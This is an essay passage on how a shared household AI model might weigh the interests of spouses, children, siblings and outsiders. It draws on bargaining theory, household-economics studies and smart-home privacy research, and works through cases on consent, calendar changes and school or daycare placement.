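To illustrate the first two, suppose a husband and wife have ten free hours a week to divide between them. If they can't agree, they waste time on duplicated chores and have only two hours each. A standard bargaining rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains from agreeing.

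| Situation | Wife's free hours | Husband's free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both would have two hours without an agreement | 5 | 5 |
| The wife would have none without an agreement | 4 | 6 |
| Both would have two, but the wife gives her husband's hours a quarter of the weight in her own utility | 3.5 | 6.5 |

If the husband gave his wife's hours the same weight, they would be back at five hours each. The couple agrees in all three situations, so an assistant that checked only for agreement couldn't tell which situation they were in.

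Sen discusses reports that a typical rural woman in India, if asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer about her family's welfare instead. He argues that her own welfare is still a meaningful idea, since illness and hunger are bad for her whatever she says. People in bad circumstances may also learn to want only what seems possible, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences.

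But Sen also distinguishes people's well-being from their goals, which may include other things. A mother who gives up her evenings to take her children swimming may be doing what she wants. An assistant that overruled her for her own good would be making a different mistake, that of treating her well-being as her only goal.

*Women's Power in the Household* (Jayachandran and Voena, 2025) concludes that women have less power than their husbands in most opposite-sex couples. In many low- and middle-income countries, fewer than half of women report any role in fundamental family decisions. What couples do may also differ from what they say they want. In *Are Men's Preferences for Couple Equity Misperceived?* (Boneva, Brás-Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 24,000 people in six countries, most men in every country said they preferred an equitable division of tasks. Some may have given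 the answer that sounded best. Even so, an assistant that assumed couples wanted their current division of housework could be wrong about both partners.

An experiment with married couples in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh suggests that even a preference shared by both partners can depend on what they have tried. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, 71% of men and 59% of women initially wanted the husband to take a six-month job if only one spouse could have it. The researchers then gave the same work to either the husband or the wife, chosen at random. Fifteen months later, they offered each couple a one-week job and asked each partner privately who should take it.

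Women who had worked for just six weeks were 19.1 percentage points more likely to want the job than women whose husbands had worked. Their husbands were 25.8 points more likely to want their wives to take the job than men who had worked themselves. Both comparisons are with couples in which the husband had worked, so some of the difference may come from the men's jobs strengthening the original preference.

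That preference also had some justification. Wives became less depressed and felt a greater sense of purpose when their husbands worked, while husbands' well-being didn't detectably change when their wives did. The Institute therefore suggests letting both partners try working and then choose for themselves. Similarly, a household assistant could propose a month's trial of a different routine without declaring the old one unfair.

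### Who speaks for the household?

One person usually sets up a household's technology, and an assistant may treat that person's wishes as everyone's. Smart home researchers call this person the primary user, defined in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) as the one who owns, installs and manages the devices. Geeng and Roesner, in a study summarised in *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), found that this was usually a man, and that he gained power because the others relied on him to make changes. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, found the same pattern in many of the workers' own homes, where men managed the settings and permissions while women were more often "passenger users" about whom the devices collected data.

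This arrangement is often just convenient, but it is dangerous if one partner is abusive. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020; IPV stands for intimate partner violence) describes abusers who delete a device's history to make their partners doubt their own memories. It also cites tests of 19 popular devices, 16 of which had trouble removing a former user's access, even after a password change or an explicit request. Products may have improved since then, but an assistant that can also change appointments and send messages would give an abuser more ways to cause harm.

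Children have even less say. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) widely agreed that parents could use smart devices to exert too much control over teenagers. Baines (2017), in *Family interests and medical decisions for children*, objects more generally that if "the family's interests" means something beyond the interests of its members, somebody has to say what they are, usually the parents. An appeal to the family's interests can then become a claim that parents should decide.

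Baines considers Ross's reply that parents can represent the family as well as themselves, and that even infants influence their decisions. Baines answers that parents can do this but are not guaranteed to. He accepts that parents must sometimes put one child's interests second, for example when a sibling's need is greater. Groll (2014) recommends weighing each member's interests openly in such cases. An assistant could follow this advice by listing how a plan affects each child, including those too young to answer questions.

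### Learning about people who never agreed

If only a toddler's mother uses an assistant, it can't plan for exactly one parent to be home in the evening unless she tells it the father's evening plans, and he may never have agreed to her sharing them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern an AI agent's effects on people who have never used it.

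Withdrawing consent is also harder when information concerns two people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that other agents may keep acting on permission a user has withdrawn, and recipients may already have stored the data. Suppose the father asks the assistant to forget his calendar. If the mother's profile still contains the rule "never book Thursdays", that rule reveals that he is usually out then.

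*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes giving each agent in a home a separate memory. An AI therapist would have to ask a teenager before telling the household manager anything from their conversations. This protects the teenager, but the household manager can't plan around a problem it hasn't been told about. A reasonable compromise is to share only the constraint, such as "not free on Thursday from six to eight", and keep the reason private. That still reveals something, so the teenager should be able to refuse.

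Instructions to a language model are not enough to enforce these limits. In the confidentiality test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of questions. They recommend having separate software check who may see what. In a family, that software would also need to stop the account's administrator from giving themselves access.

### Fairness to people outside the family

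A system can respect everyone in a family and still treat other people unfairly. In the Koriyama simulation, some single-child families lost daycare places because siblings got priority. Normative individualism doesn't rule out sibling priority, since siblings' interests in being together count too, but it does rule out counting the same interests twice.

A system that adds up a mother's utility, a father's and "the family's" may count the parents' wishes twice, while a person who lives alone counts once. Lovett and Riedener discuss a similar problem with voting. An executive at Goldman Sachs might like the bank to have a vote, but everyone else has a strong interest in her not getting an extra vote through her employer.

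Even without double counting, a preference for being together does not automatically entitle a group to the best places. Suppose the two siblings from the first section compete with two only children for two places at school A and two at school B. As before, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1 to each child, and the siblings' family gains an additional 6 if they attend the same school.

| Placement | Siblings' family | Two only children | Total |
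|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings at A | 10 | 1 + 1 | 12 |
| Siblings at B | 8 | 2 + 2 | 12 |
| Siblings split | 3 | 2 + 1 | 6 |

If a point counts equally for everyone, there is a strong case for keeping the siblings together but none for giving them the better school. A coin toss between the first two placements would be fairer than a rule that always puts siblings first. The case for sibling priority is stronger when A is the only school with room for both. A city could therefore check whether siblings can stay together elsewhere before giving them a place that an only child wants.

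### One spouse rearranges the other's week

Suppose a couple with a toddler shares an assistant that can change both their calendars. The husband wants to work late on Tuesday and Thursday, so he tells it to cancel his wife's Tuesday class and move her Thursday shift "for the family". They may have agreed to this, or she may not know about it. The assistant could follow one of four rules.

| Rule | Advantage | Cost |
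|---|---|---|
| Obey | Saves time if the wife has already agreed | Gives control of her week to whoever gives the order |
| Ask everyone affected | Lets her refuse or suggest something else | Causes delays and interruptions, and gives each person a veto |
| Guarantee each person a minimum | Protects her most important time without constant questions | Somebody has to set the minimum, and it may be too low |
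| Decline | Avoids taking sides | Leaves the childcare problem unsolved, even if they agree |

Obeying the husband is hard to defend here. The toddler needs someone at home, but that is as good a reason to refuse the husband's extra work as to cancel the wife's class. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant's rules about authority should rest on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest its decisions. The class and the shift are the wife's commitments, so the husband needs her permission to change them.

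Asking her is the best default, since waiting for an answer does little harm compared with losing a shift. To avoid repeated questions, she could give standing permission for small changes, such as moving a grocery delivery, and withdraw it at any time. The assistant should ask her privately, because she may find it easier to agree than to refuse in front of her husband. But it can't ask everyone a change might affect. Her manager and classmates have some interest in the result, but the assistant needs to ask the manager only about the shift.

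Requiring a wife's consent protects her less if she agrees to everything. Guaranteed minimums could help, such as two free evenings a week for each parent and a rule that neither can cancel the other's work or medical appointments. They could also improve her bargaining position. In the earlier example, a wife who would have had no free time without an agreement got four of the ten hours. If she were sure of two hours even without an agreement, she would get five. But an assistant can protect time on a calendar much more easily than it can make a husband come home to look after the toddler.

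Declining makes sense if the husband asks the assistant to hide the changes or lock his wife out of her calendar, but it is too cautious as a general policy. Yang and colleagues note that refusing legitimate requests has real downsides, and a couple who have already agreed would have to make every change by hand.

### When asking everyone does harm

Asking for consent at every step can also break arrangements that people value. Suppose three adult siblings take turns visiting their elderly father on Sundays. Each is glad to have the rota, but on any given Sunday, the one whose turn it is might prefer to stay at home. An assistant that asked "Do you still want to go?" every week, and cancelled the visit after a no, would soon leave the father without visitors. The siblings made the rota so that the visits wouldn't depend on how each of them felt that morning.

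Baines quotes the view that family members must think about "what is best for all concerned", not only about themselves. Gilbert's account of joint commitment similarly explains why one sibling can't cancel the agreement alone. Many such agreements are informal. *You Just Assume It Is In There, I Guess* (2022) describes research on households whose smart devices lacked suitable controls for sharing. Some households coped by agreeing not to use certain features. An assistant that recognised only the permissions in its settings would miss these agreements and might offer to turn the features back on.

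The siblings should therefore consent to the rota as a whole and be able to leave it. A sister who no longer wants to take part could give a month's notice, so the others have time to rearrange their visits. If she is ill on her Sunday, the assistant should find someone else without asking the others to approve her absence.
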